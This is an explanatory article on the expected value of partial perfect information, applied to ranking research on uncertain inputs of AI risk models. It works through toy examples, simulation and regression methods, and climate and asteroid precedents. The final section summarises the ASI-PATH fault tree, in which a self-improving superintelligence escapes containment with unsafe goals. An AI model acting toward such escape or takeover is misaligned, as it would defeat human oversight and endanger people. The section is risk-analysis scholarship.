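# Value of partial perfect information in AI risk models: which uncertain inputs to research first

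## How the value of learning one input is defined and computed

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision-maker could learn the exact value of one uncertain quantity before choosing. Analysts use it to rank uncertainties. Quantities with a high EVPPI are good candidates for research. If a quantity's EVPPI is zero, it is not worth studying on its own for that decision, however uncertain it is. The idea grew out of business statistics around 1960, and health economists have used it heavily since. It applies to any decision based on a model with uncertain inputs, including AI risk models, which have many such inputs.

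An AI risk model is a set of assumptions, written as equations or a chain of probabilities, that turns judgements about AI and its surroundings into an estimate of the likelihood and severity of some harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, estimates average yearly risk in nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack, each at three levels of AI capability. Such models need numbers that nobody knows well. Typical inputs are timelines (probability distributions over when AI of a stated capability will arrive) and capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which the modeller assumes the risk, or the right response to it, changes).

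Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of such inputs when the form of the model is taken as given. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form itself, including which events belong in the model and how they combine. EVPPI is ordinarily used for parametric uncertainty, and everything below takes the model's form as given.

Research on these inputs takes money and the time of scarce experts, so the inputs have to be prioritized. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends focusing on experiments that "maximize the value of information", which it explains as those that could most change the uncertainty around the risk. In decision analysis, "value of information" has a narrower meaning, and using that meaning instead can reverse the ranking of inputs.

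### Perfect, partial and sample information

A value-of-information calculation starts from a decision. The analyst needs a list of options, a probability distribution over the uncertain inputs, and a score for each option under each combination of input values. The score is the option's net benefit, which is the value of its outcome minus its cost, both in the same unit. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) gives the usual form in health economics, where the analyst multiplies a treatment's effect on health by what the payer will spend on a unit of health, then subtracts the treatment's cost. The unit need not be money. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes a hypothetical clinic director who measures everything in patients cured. The director measures even the cost of a drug trial this way,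 mostly by the trial's effect on how many of its participants are cured.

Someone who must choose now does best, on average, by taking the option with the highest expected net benefit. Someone who could first learn every input would instead pick the best option for each state of the world. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gap between the two:

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}\left\{\max_d NB_d(X)\right\} - \max_d \mathbb{E}\left\{NB_d(X)\right\}$$

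Here *d* runs over the options, *X* stands for all the uncertain inputs, *NB* is net benefit, and 𝔼 means an average weighted by probability. The terms on either side of the minus sign both involve averaging and picking the best option, but in opposite order. Picking after learning *X* can never do worse than picking before, so EVPI is never negative.

EVPPI applies the same comparison to one input, or to a named group of inputs, while the others stay uncertain. Writing *X*ᵢ for the input in question:

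$$\text{EVPPI}(X_i) = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left\{\max_d \mathbb{E}\left(NB_d(X) \mid X_i\right)\right\} - \max_d \mathbb{E}\left\{NB_d(X)\right\}$$

The inner average covers everything still unknown once *X*ᵢ is known. The decision maker then picks the option that looks best. The outer average covers the possible values of *X*ᵢ, because nobody knows in advance which one the research would reveal.

Real studies do not deliver exact values. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from a particular study with data *y*, which reduces uncertainty without removing it:

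$$\text{EVSI}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left\{\max_d \mathbb{E}\left(NB_d(X) \mid y\right)\right\} - \max_d \mathbb{E}\left\{NB_d(X)\right\}$$

Sources differ somewhat on whom to credit. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) traces the first detailed account to Raiffa and Schlaifer, whose book defines both EVPI and EVSI. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2018) credits the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who considered how much a firm about to bid for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to tell it what its rivals will bid.

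These formulas assume a risk-neutral decision maker, for whom a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as losing 1 for certain. Other measures exist for people who are not risk-neutral. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility from the most a person should be willing to pay for the information, and advises against relying on the gain in utility where attitude to risk is important. The text below uses the risk-neutral version, which is the one in general use.

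### A model with three inputs

A small model makes the definitions concrete. Its numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. A funder can pay 1 for a safety programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost 100. Three things are uncertain, each with two equally likely values, and independent of one another:

- T, timing: advanced AI arrives within ten years, or it does not. If it does not, the model contains no catastrophe.
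- A, ability: if AI arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 20% when systems cross a dangerous capability threshold and 2% when they do not.
- E, effectiveness: the programme removes 50% of the risk, or 10%.

On average, the chance of arrival is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 0.11, and the share of risk removed is 0.30. Since the inputs are independent, the averages multiply, and the programme's expected net benefit is 100 × 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.30 − 1 = 0.65. Doing nothing has a net benefit of 0, so the funder should pay for the programme.

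Because the funder already plans to pay for the programme, learning an input has value only if the result would change her mind. If she learns T and AI will arrive, the programme's expected net benefit rises to 2.3 and she funds it, as she would have anyway. If AI will not arrive, she keeps the 1 she would have wasted. That saving has probability one half, so the EVPPI of T is 0.50. Learning A saves her 0.70 if systems will not cross the threshold, because the programme would then lose that much on average. This also has probability one half, so the EVPPI of A is 0.35. Learning E saves her 0.45 if the programme is weak, again with probability one half, so the EVPPI of E is 0.225. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) calls the saving under one particular value of the input the conditional value of partial perfect information, and EVPPI is the average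 of this saving over all the input's possible values.

Computing the EVPI involves eight equally likely combinations of values. Paying for the programme loses 1 in each of the four where AI does not arrive, and 0.8 in the one where AI arrives, the threshold is not crossed and the programme is weak. In the remaining three it breaks even or gains. The losses total 4.8, and dividing by eight gives an EVPI of 0.60. This method works because, as Raiffa and Schlaifer proved, the EVPI always equals the expected regret of the choice that looks best now, which here is paying for the programme.

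The illustration also shows why the chance of being wrong is a poor measure of how much to worry. Paying for the programme is a mistake in five cases out of eight, but the loss is never more than 1. Refusing to pay is a mistake in only two cases out of eight, but in one of them it forgoes a net benefit of 9. Heath and colleagues make the same point about medical decisions, where a treatment's probability of being cost-effective can greatly overstate how sensitive the choice is to better evidence.

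### Why the values do not add up

The three EVPPIs sum to 1.075, well above the 0.60 that complete knowledge is worth, because they overlap. Learning that AI will not arrive and learning that the threshold will not be crossed would each save the funder from the same purchase, so adding the EVPPIs counts that saving more than once.

Learning T and A together is worth 0.60, all of the EVPI. Learning T and E together is worth 0.50, no more than T alone, and learning A and E together is worth 0.35, no more than A alone. Although E is worth 0.225 to a funder who can learn nothing else, it adds nothing for one who will learn T or A. Knowing T makes E useless because even the weak programme pays for itself on average if AI is certain to arrive, and even the strong one fails if it is certain not to.

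The EVPPIs of single inputs can also add up to less than the EVPI. Suppose the programme's price rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. Its expected net benefit is now −2.35, so the funder declines, and information has value only if it could change her decision. Learning a single favourable fact would not change it, because the expected net benefit would rise only to −0.7 if arrival were certain, −1 if the threshold were crossed, and −1.25 if the programme were strong. Each input therefore has an EVPPI of zero. But there is a one in eight chance that all three facts are favourable, in which case the programme gains 6, so the EVPI is 0.75. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* describes both patterns in general terms, as subadditive and superadditive information values.

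EVPPI is commonly used to screen inputs one at a time. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (Johnson, Woodcock and colleagues, 2019) recommends computing the EVPPI of each input and giving up further research on those where it is low. Applied one input at a time to the programme that costs 4, that rule would stop all research even though complete knowledge is worth 0.75. Computing EVPPI for groups as well, at least for inputs that multiply each other, avoids this error. Chains of multiplied probabilities are a natural way to model AI risk, so the error is a real possibility there.

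### A different decision, a different ranking

Now suppose that the funder has committed the money and must choose between this programme and another that also costs 1 but is certain to remove exactly 25% of the risk. The risk model is unchanged. The original programme still has the higher expected net benefit, 0.65 against 0.375.

Learning T is now worthless, because the original programme is better on average if AI arrives, and both programmes waste the same 1 if it does not. Learning A is also worthless, because a higher or lower chance of catastrophe scales the benefits of both programmes by the same factor and never reverses their order. Only E can reverse it. If the original programme is the weak version, the funder switches, and her expected net benefit rises from −0.45 to 0.375. This gain of 0.825 has a probability of one half, so the EVPPI of E is 0.4125, which equals the EVPI.

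If she also has the option of keeping her money, T and A return to exactly their old values and E keeps its new one, so E moves from last place to second. The table lists these results and one for a programme priced at 1.65, where paying and declining are equally good on average. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Decision | T | A | E | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 for the programme, or decline | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
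| Pay 1.65 for it, or decline | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.55 | 1.0875 |
| Pay 4 for it, or decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| This programme, or the one that surely removes 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.4125 | 0.4125 |
| Either programme, or neither | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.4125 | 0.975 |

The ranking of inputs therefore depends on the decision as well as the model. Two organisations could use the same model of AI risk, with the same numbers, and be right to fund different research because one is deciding whether to act and the other how. The row for 1.65 also shows that information is worth most when the choice is close. Heath and colleagues found this in a model of influenza vaccination, where EVPI and EVPPI both peak at the price of health at which vaccinating and not vaccinating break even.

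A figure computed for one decision can understate the value of research that informs many decisions. In an air pollution example from Johnson and colleagues, better data on the pollution level in São Paulo improves estimates only for that city, while better data on how pollution causes stroke also improves estimates for London. A model of São Paulo alone therefore misses part of the stroke data's value. AI timelines seem to be a similarly shared input, since a government, a safety laboratory and an insurer could all use a better estimate. To capture that shared value, an analyst has to include the decisions of all three in the calculation.

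### Ranking by variance, and what it is good for

Modellers who have no decision to make usually rank inputs by how much of the variance in the model's output would disappear, on average, if each input became known. In the illustration, the obvious output is the probability of catastrophe without any programme, which is 20%, 2% or zero depending on T and A. T explains about 43% of its variance and A about 29%. The rest comes from their interaction, since the threshold matters only if AI arrives. E explains none of the variance, because the effectiveness of a programme doesn't affect how dangerous the world is without it.

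For the funder deciding whether to pay 1, this ranking puts T and A in the right order but misses the value of E. For the funder choosing between two programmes, it is exactly wrong, because it gives all the weight to T and A when only E can affect her choice.

Switching to a more relevant output helps somewhat. The variance of the original programme's net benefit gives E some weight, about 12%, compared with 26% for T and 18% for A, each taken singly. But those shares are the same whether the programme costs 1 or 4, because subtracting a constant does not change a variance, while the single-input EVPPIs go from substantial at the first cost to zero at the second. For choosing between programmes, the variance of the difference between their net benefits is a better guide. E explains 29% of it, T 2% and A 1%. Anyone limited to variances should at least use the variance of the difference between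 the options.

There is nevertheless a decision for which variance is exactly the right measure. Suppose that the task is only to report a number, such as the probability of catastrophe, and that the penalty for error grows with its square. The "options" are then all the numbers one could report. The best report is the average of the output *Y*, and the expected penalty is its variance. Learning an input exactly is worth the expected reduction in that variance:

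$$\text{EVPPI}(X_i) = \operatorname{var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left\{\operatorname{var}(Y \mid X_i)\right\}$$

Jackson and colleagues use this version for a model of HIV prevalence in the United Kingdom. The model combines surveys, registers and expert beliefs, and its aim is often just a good estimate, not a choice among fixed policies. Johnson and colleagues recommend this version for public health models in general, and note that it can also be expressed as a percentage of variance explained, which is easier to read. A variance-based ranking is thus an EVPPI ranking for someone whose only task is to estimate. The ranking can change if the squared penalty is replaced by one proportional to the size of the error, which makes the median the best estimate to report.

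The advice in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suits an organisation that wants a more precise estimate of the risk. To find the inputs that deserve more work, it offers a sensitivity analysis, to see which input's uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the risk, and a search for the disagreement between experts that most changes the result. Neither method considers the options a decision-maker could choose between, and neither does Borgonovo's delta, the measure used in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Delta compares the whole distribution of the risk before and after fixing one factor, so it detects changes in shape that variance misses. But it only measures how much a belief would change, and even a large change in belief may not change what anybody does.

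### Computing it by nested simulation

With eight combinations of inputs, arithmetic is enough. But a realistic model may have dozens of continuous inputs, and then the formulas have no closed-form solution. Analysts use simulation instead, and the oldest method follows the definition literally.

The analyst draws one value of the input of interest from its distribution and holds it fixed. She then draws the other inputs many times, computes every option's net benefit for each draw, averages the results for each option, and records the highest average. She repeats this process for many values of the input of interest, averages the recorded numbers, and subtracts the highest expected net benefit under current knowledge. The method is called nested because one simulation runs inside another. A thousand outer draws with a thousand inner draws each require a million runs of the model for one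 input.

The estimate is also biased upward. Goda derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Each inner average carries some random error. When the analyst picks the highest average, she tends to pick one that error has raised, so the gain she records tends to be too high.

The choice between two programmes shows how large this bias can be. The true EVPPI of T there is zero. With one inner draw per round, the inner "average" is a single fully specified world, so the analyst is picking the best option with complete knowledge, and the method returns the EVPI of 0.4125 however many outer rounds she runs. With two inner draws it returns about 0.28, and the estimate approaches zero only as the inner sample grows large. The best mean under current knowledge has the same kind of bias when it is also estimated by simulation.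 Goda notes that because the method subtracts this mean, nobody can say in general whether the final estimate is too high or too low.

More computing power reduces the error only slowly. In ordinary simulation the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Goda shows that nested simulation cannot match that rate. If the analyst splits her runs evenly between outer and inner draws, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the total, and the same improvement takes ten thousand times as many runs. Goda's own method removes the bias. It estimates the differences between results from successively larger inner samples, chooses at random how large a sample to use each time, and weights the differences so that on average they add up to the exact answer. The method requires sampling the remaining inputs conditional on the fixed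 one, which is easy when the inputs are independent and can be hard otherwise.

### Computing it by regression

Health economists now mostly avoid the inner simulation. The method that Heath and colleagues judged best in their review, which the statistician Mark Strong and colleagues had published the year before, needs a single set of runs:

1. Draw a few thousand complete sets of input values from their distributions.
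2. Run the model on each set and record the net benefit of every option.
3. For each option, fit a regression of net benefit on the input of interest.
4. Read off the fitted value for each option in each run, take the highest, and average these maxima over all the runs.
5. Subtract the highest of the options' mean fitted values.

The regression method works because the net benefit in any one run is the average net benefit for that value of the input, plus a deviation that comes from the other inputs and averages to zero. A regression estimates that average from the noisy runs, so the fitted curve can replace the inner simulation. In the three-input illustration, regressing the net benefit of paying against T gives a fitted value close to 2.3 in the runs where AI arrives and −1 in the rest, while the net benefit of declining is always 0. Choosing the option with the higher fitted value in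 each run gives an average of 1.15. Always paying, the better single choice, averages 0.65, so learning T is worth 0.50, as found earlier. The same runs can be reused to calculate the value of learning A, E or any pair of inputs.

The regression has to be flexible because nobody knows the shape of the curve in advance. A common choice is a generalised additive model, which fits the data with a sum of smooth curves. It is very fast for one input, but Heath and colleagues warn that it becomes unstable for groups of six or more. Gaussian processes, a more general way of fitting smooth surfaces, can handle larger groups, but their computing time rises with the cube of the number of runs. A cruder method for single inputs sorts the runs by the value of the input, divides them into bins and takes the best option in each bin. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the number of bins. With very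 many bins it rises towards the EVPI, the same error that a small inner sample produces, and with very few it falls towards zero.

Heath and colleagues compared the methods on their vaccination model, which has 28 uncertain inputs and two options, to offer the vaccine or not. Nested simulation took about 55 minutes for each input, even with a smaller inner sample than the researchers wanted. The Gaussian process took two to four seconds, and the additive model took negligible time. All the methods ranked the same two inputs highest. For the top input, a probability of a clinical outcome, nested simulation estimated a value of 1.06 and both regressions estimated 1.11.

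The two methods agree less on the lower-ranked inputs. For four of them, additive regression gave an EVPPI of 0.00 and nested simulation gave 0.06 or 0.07, while the simulation error in the baseline alone was around 0.04. The order of inputs near the bottom of such a ranking is therefore mostly noise. Heath and colleagues advise reporting no more than one or two decimal places.

Jackson and colleagues extended the regression method to problems of pure estimation, where the value of learning an input is the variance of the fitted values. Johnson and colleagues point out that the calculation takes two lines of code in R, a statistical programming language. An AI risk model that already runs by simulation produces most of what the method needs, but it may not record the net benefit of each option. To add that record, someone has to write the options down.

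Choosing the probability distributions is harder than doing the computation. When there are no data on an input, Johnson and colleagues recommend a deliberately wide distribution, because an input whose EVPPI stays low even then is safe to drop. This is sensible when widening the distribution doesn't change its mean. But for a quantity such as a small probability, stretching the distribution upwards also raises the mean, which can make a close decision less close and make other inputs look less valuable than they are.

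### Why EVPPI caps what a study is worth

EVPPI is useful even though a funder will never learn the true value of T, because no study that bears only on T can be worth more. If a forecasting study gives a noisy reading of T, someone who knew T exactly could simulate a reading with the same amount of noise, act on it, and do just as well on average as someone who had paid for the study. Acting on T itself would be at least as good. The study's EVSI therefore cannot exceed the EVPPI of T, however large or well designed the study is.

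A funder can therefore use EVPPI to screen out studies. If a study of one input would cost more than that input's EVPPI, the funder can reject it without working out what the study might find. If it would cost less, it may still not be worth funding, and the next step is to calculate the EVSI and subtract the cost of the research. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls the result the expected net benefit of sampling. The paper reports that a growing number of health technology assessment agencies recommend value-of-information analysis, and that EVSI could once take weeks or months to compute because each imagined data set needed its own inner simulation. Most analysts therefore calculated only EVPI and EVPPI until newer approximations made EVSI faster to compute by reusing the same simulation runs as the regression method.

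Costs and values must be on the same scale to be compared. Health economists usually compute value per patient, then multiply by the number of people the decision affects. *vop_poc_nz* (2025), a paper on software for such analyses, describes this step for EVPI. In the three-input illustration, the loss of 100 already covers everyone, so the value of 0.50 for T can be compared directly with the programme's price of 1. A study of timelines that cost more than half as much as the programme would be a bad purchase for that funder.

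The cap holds only for data that inform the rest of the model solely through the input in question, as Jackson and colleagues state. Much AI research does not meet this condition. An experiment that measures how fast a dangerous ability is improving is evidence about both when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will cross the threshold, so its cap is the EVPPI of T and A together. For the programme that costs 4, a study that informed only T or only A would be worth nothing, but one that informed both could be worth up to 0.50.

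## Two precedents: climate change and asteroid impacts

No one appears to have published an EVPPI ranking for a full AI risk model, so the closest precedents come from other global risks with long horizons and little data. Economists have estimated the value of climate research since the 1990s, and the risk analyst Anthony Barrett has done the same for research on asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

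### Which climate inputs came first

The main decision in climate economics is how far and how soon to cut emissions. Cuts cost money now and prevent damage decades later, and both amounts are uncertain. An integrated assessment model calculates them together by linking a model of the economy and its greenhouse gas emissions to a model of the climate, then converting the warming into economic losses. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) used PRICE, a probabilistic extension of earlier models of this type. They tried five approaches to valuing better information, both for all the uncertain parameters together and for individual ones.

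Two economic inputs ranked first, the damage that climate change does and the cost of reducing emissions. Resolving both would supply 75% of the value of improved knowledge, with the rest coming from all the other inputs, including the geophysics. This ranking makes sense because the best policy balances the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions against the harm that tonne would do. Abatement costs and damages enter that comparison directly, while the physics of warming matters only through its effect on damages.

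Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge instead estimated the value of learning more about a single physical input, the transient climate response. This is the rise in global mean temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide has grown by 1% a year for 70 years, roughly doubling. The traditional range is 1 to 2.8°C. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), Hope found with his own model, PAGE09, that halving this range would have a net present value of about $10.3 trillion if the result came in time to adjust emissions by 2020. Halving the range provides less than perfect information, so the EVPPI of the transient response in that model must be at least as large.

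Hope's result is consistent with the earlier ranking. He singled out the transient response as "the physical parameter that has the most influence" on uncertainty about climate impacts. That reason is close to a variance-based one, and it compares physical parameters only with each other. Information about the transient response could be very valuable even if information about damages is worth more.

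In later models of policy choices, economic inputs have mostly ranked first as well. One candidate for research is the harm done at high temperatures, since most empirical studies of damage stop at about 3°C of warming. Climate sensitivity is more prominent when the output is an estimate, such as the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more tonne of emissions), as the difference between the two kinds of ranking would suggest.

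The value of information also depends on the available options. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (2022) applies the method to cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere, which could moderate some climate hazards much more cheaply than other climate measures. Governments with this option in reserve would probably gain less from learning the climate's sensitivity early and more from learning whether the particles work safely.

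Since Hope's study, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, between its fifth and sixth assessment reports. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report*, find that the narrower range, taken at face value, would make a policymaker less willing to act. But a policymaker who combines the new report with earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule may become more willing to act, depending on what those beliefs were.

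### Delay, discounting and the assumption that somebody acts

Information is worth less the later it arrives, because decisions made in the meantime have to do without it. Nordhaus and Popp estimated that resolving uncertainty sooner is worth $1 billion to $2 billion for each year gained. Hope's estimate of $10.3 trillion falls to $9.7 trillion if emissions can respond only by 2030, a loss of about $60 billion for each year of delay. That yearly figure is at least 30 times larger than Nordhaus and Popp's, even though it covers a partial improvement in one input and theirs covers all the inputs. The studies also used different models, nearly two decades apart, and neither figure should be applied to another risk.

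In Hope's estimate, a ten-year delay reduces the value of the information by only about 6%. By comparison, delaying all the benefits by ten years would cut their present value by about 26% at a 3% discount rate. The small loss suggests that most of the value comes from emissions decisions after 2030, which the delayed information could still inform.

Learning also tends to be gradual. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* compares a planner who knows the climate sensitivity from the start with one who never learns it and one who acts first and learns in stages. Perfect information already has value at the beginning of the century, but the value of learning in stages becomes apparent only in the second half. The planner who never learns expands biomass energy more than the planner with perfect information, because the former can never rule out high warming.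 An EVPPI calculated as if the answer were available immediately can be far higher than the value of a slow research programme.

The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model marks down future costs and benefits, affects these values in two ways. First, it changes their scale. For example, $1 trillion of damage avoided 85 years from now is worth about $280 billion today at a rate of 1.5%, and about $36 billion at 4%. A research result whose benefits all came that late would be worth almost nine-tenths less at the higher rate.

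The discount rate also affects what the planner would do without the research, and therefore how the research could change the plan. *Optimal carbon emissions and the social cost of carbon* (Hope, 2008) reports that the best path in an earlier version of the PAGE model lets emissions in 2020 rise 34% above their level in 2000, then cuts them by 88% by 2100. With the assumptions of the Stern Review, a British government report that used a low discount rate, the same model's best path cuts emissions by 55% by 2020. The discount rate may not account for the whole gap. A planner who intends to cut emissions by half gains most from learning that the climate is insensitive, while one who intends to let them rise gains most from learning that it is sensitive. People disagree about the rate partly on ethical grounds, so climate research will not settle the disagreement.

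All of these sums also assume that someone acts on the results. Hope states that the $10 trillion depends on governments re-optimizing emissions when the information arrives. *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* values better observation systems at trillions of dollars, assuming that society switches to lower emissions once measurements establish a high sensitivity with enough confidence. If governments would respond late or not at all, the research is worth less to them.

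### How a fixed target can make information look harmful

Some climate policy starts from a temperature limit, and the planner looks for the cheapest way to stay under it without pricing the damage from warming. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (Khabbazan, 2022) points out that information about the climate can then have a negative expected value, which is impossible for an ordinary EVPI.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that three levels of climate sensitivity are equally likely, that staying under the limit would cost 1, 2 or 9 depending on the level, and that the policy must stay under the limit with a probability of at least two-thirds. A planner who doesn't know the sensitivity spends 2 and accepts exceeding the limit if the sensitivity is at its highest level. Once she knows the sensitivity, she can no longer spread the risk over three possibilities, so she has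 to meet the limit in every case, at an average cost of 4. Learning the sensitivity raises her average cost by 2, but only because the rule forbids her to keep her old policy. Khabbazan applies a remedy, cost-risk analysis, in an updated version of PRICE. It weighs the expected cost of cutting emissions against the risk of exceeding the limit, so the planner can again trade one for the other.

### Barrett's comparison of asteroid tracking and food stockpiles

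The collapse of civilization is even harder to price. Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) cites estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett thinks the values governments usually place on a statistical life may be inappropriate at that scale, so he ranks measures by cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the annual probability of global catastrophe per dollar spent.

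Barrett's example, which he describes as very simple and notional, has three hazards. His probability distributions for a catastrophe average about 1 in 1.7 million a year for visible asteroids and comets, 1 in 130,000 for dark comets and 1 in 2,700 for large-scale nuclear war. The probability is lowest for visible objects because astronomers have already found most of the large ones. It is much more uncertain for dark comets, which are hard to see before they are on course to hit.

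Tracking and redirecting objects costs $7.5 billion, or $250 million a year for thirty years, and protects only against the visible ones. A year's food for seven billion people costs $1,800 billion, at 70 cents per person per day, and helps against all three hazards. Barrett assumes that a measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from each hazard it covers, with every value in that range equally likely. He ran the model 10,000 times with nuclear war included and 10,000 times without it. The table inverts his results to show what each measure costs per one-in-a-million cut in the annual probability of catastrophe.

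| Hazards counted | Tracking | Food stockpile | Better measure, and probability that it is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | $25 billion | $10 billion | Stockpile, 0.8 | $2 billion |
| Asteroids and comets only | $25 billion | $500 billion | Tracking, 0.999 | $400 million |

The stockpile costs 240 times as much as tracking. When only asteroids and comets count, it removes about 14 times as much risk on average, so tracking is the better buy. When nuclear war counts too, the stockpile removes over 600 times as much risk and becomes the better buy. Both rows use the same assumptions about the asteroid and comet hazard, the food and the costs. The value of perfect information rises fivefold when nuclear war is included because the choice between the two options is closer.

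EVPPI can't show that a model's scope is too narrow, because the scope isn't one of the model's uncertain inputs. Barrett's wider version still omits pandemics, although he notes that stockpiled food could also help in one. He recommends starting with a broad, shallow model of many hazards and adding detail where value-of-information calculations show that it's worthwhile. A model confined to AI would similarly undervalue any measure that also protects against other dangers.

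### A value of information without a price on lives

Barrett asks how much a funder could pay for research before research and action together became less cost-effective than acting at once. Let the best measure before research cost $c_b$ and reduce the annual probability of catastrophe by $\Delta_b$, and let $c_a$ and $\Delta_a$ be the same quantities for the best measure after research. The most that the funder should pay, *w*, makes the two ratios equal:

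$$\frac{\Delta_b}{c_b} = \frac{\Delta_a}{c_a + w}$$

Solving for *w* and averaging over the uncertain inputs gives his formula for the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{CEEVPI} = \mathbb{E}\left[c_b\,\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_b} - c_a\right]$$

The badness of a catastrophe would multiply both sides of the first equation, so it cancels, and the funder never has to put a price on lives. It cancels only because Barrett treats every event above a chosen threshold as equally bad. He acknowledges that people may disagree about where the threshold belongs, and that decisions should favour preventing the larger catastrophes. The formula does put a price on risk reduction. It values the later measure at $c_b/\Delta_b$, which is what the funder would pay for a unit of risk reduction without any research. That price is about $10 billion per one-in-a-million reduction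 with nuclear war in scope and about $25 billion without it, so the $2 billion and the $400 million are not quite comparable.

Barrett writes that under his formula research can have positive value even if the best measure is the same before and after the research. An ordinary EVPI would be zero in that case. The difference arises because Barrett's derivation replaces a ratio of averages with an average of ratios, on the grounds that all the operations are linear. Division is not linear, so the two can differ.

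In the three-input example, averaging ratios can make worthless research appear valuable. Suppose the funder will certainly buy the programme, which costs 1 and removes either 50% or 10% of the risk. Research on its effectiveness cannot change her choice, so the average reduction is 30% both before and after she learns the answer. The ratio of averages is therefore 1, and the research is worth nothing. If we instead average the ratios, drawing the "before" and "after" values separately, the four equally likely ratios are 1, 5, 0.2 and 1. Their average is 1.8, so the research appears to be worth 0.8, most of the price of the programme. If each ratio uses the same draw for both values, it is always 1, and the research is correctly valued at zero.

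Barrett's two published figures seem free of this error. A rough calculation from his distributions, using the same draw in both places, gives totals close to $2 billion and $400 million. If so, all the value comes from cases where the choice changes. With nuclear war in scope, the choice changes in one case in five, for an average gain of about $10 billion. Without nuclear war, it changes in one case in a thousand, for an average gain of about $400 billion. The $400 million therefore comes from about ten of the 10,000 runs, and another set of runs could easily give a figure a third higher or lower.

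The formula also assigns no value to research that shows a measure isn't worth buying, because doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero and so is never the recommended option. For example, at the price implied by the stockpile, where buying it just breaks even on average, perfect information would be worth more than $500 billion to a funder who could cancel the purchase after learning that the risk was low or the food ineffective. Barrett's method suits someone who has decided to reduce risk and wants to know where to start, but it cannot help a government decide whether to spend $1,800 billion on food at all.

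### Single inputs in Barrett's model

Barrett estimates the value of information about all the inputs together and leaves individual pieces of research to an extension of the method. But his published distributions allow a simple check of each input, again only as an illustration. We can set every other input to its average and see whether any possible value of the one being checked would reverse the choice of measure.

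With nuclear war in scope, only two inputs could change the funder's choice. She would switch to tracking if the annual probability of catastrophic nuclear war were below about 1 in 7,600 (roughly a one in six chance), or if the stockpile removed less than about 18% of the nuclear risk (a one in ten chance). Learning any single fact about asteroids or comets would not change her choice, so those inputs each have an EVPPI of zero. For example, the stockpile would remain more cost-effective even if tracking removed 90% of the risk from visible objects.

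If nuclear war is out of scope, the EVPPI of every input is zero. Tracking is on average about 17 times as cost-effective as the stockpile, and no single finding would reverse that ranking. Learning that tracking removes only 10% of the risk would narrow the gap most, but it would only cut tracking's cost-effectiveness to a fifth. The stockpile would become the better choice only if there were several surprises at once, such as weak tracking, an effective stockpile and many more dark comets than expected. Perfect information about all the inputs together is therefore worth $400 million, even though learning any one of them is worth nothing, as with the safety programme that costs 4.

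### The superintelligence model that never got its values

Barrett also worked on AI. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set out a model called ASI-PATH, in which an AI improves itself until it is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into the events that would have to combine to cause it. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

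- such a superintelligence is possible
- humans create the initial AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

The diagram also marks where interventions such as review boards for risky research, funding for safety research, and confinement of the AI would act. Barrett and Baum chose not to assign probabilities, because many of the parameters are highly uncertain and estimating them would have required much more research. In a companion chapter, *Risk analysis and risk management for the artificial superintelligence research and development process* (2017), they propose comparing interventions by risk reduction per dollar, the same criterion Barrett used for asteroids.

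Later that year, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added probabilities to the model in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For convenience, they assumed that three of the conditions were certain to hold, and they chose probabilities for the other three to fit each man's arguments. Bostrom's positions gave a 51% probability of catastrophe and Goertzel's gave 10%. Baum and colleagues then weighted the positions by their own judgement of the arguments and got about 25%, which they think is probably too high. These are illustrative point estimates with no costs attached, and the paper leaves sensitivity analysis to future work. No value-of-information calculation for ASI-PATH seems to have followed.

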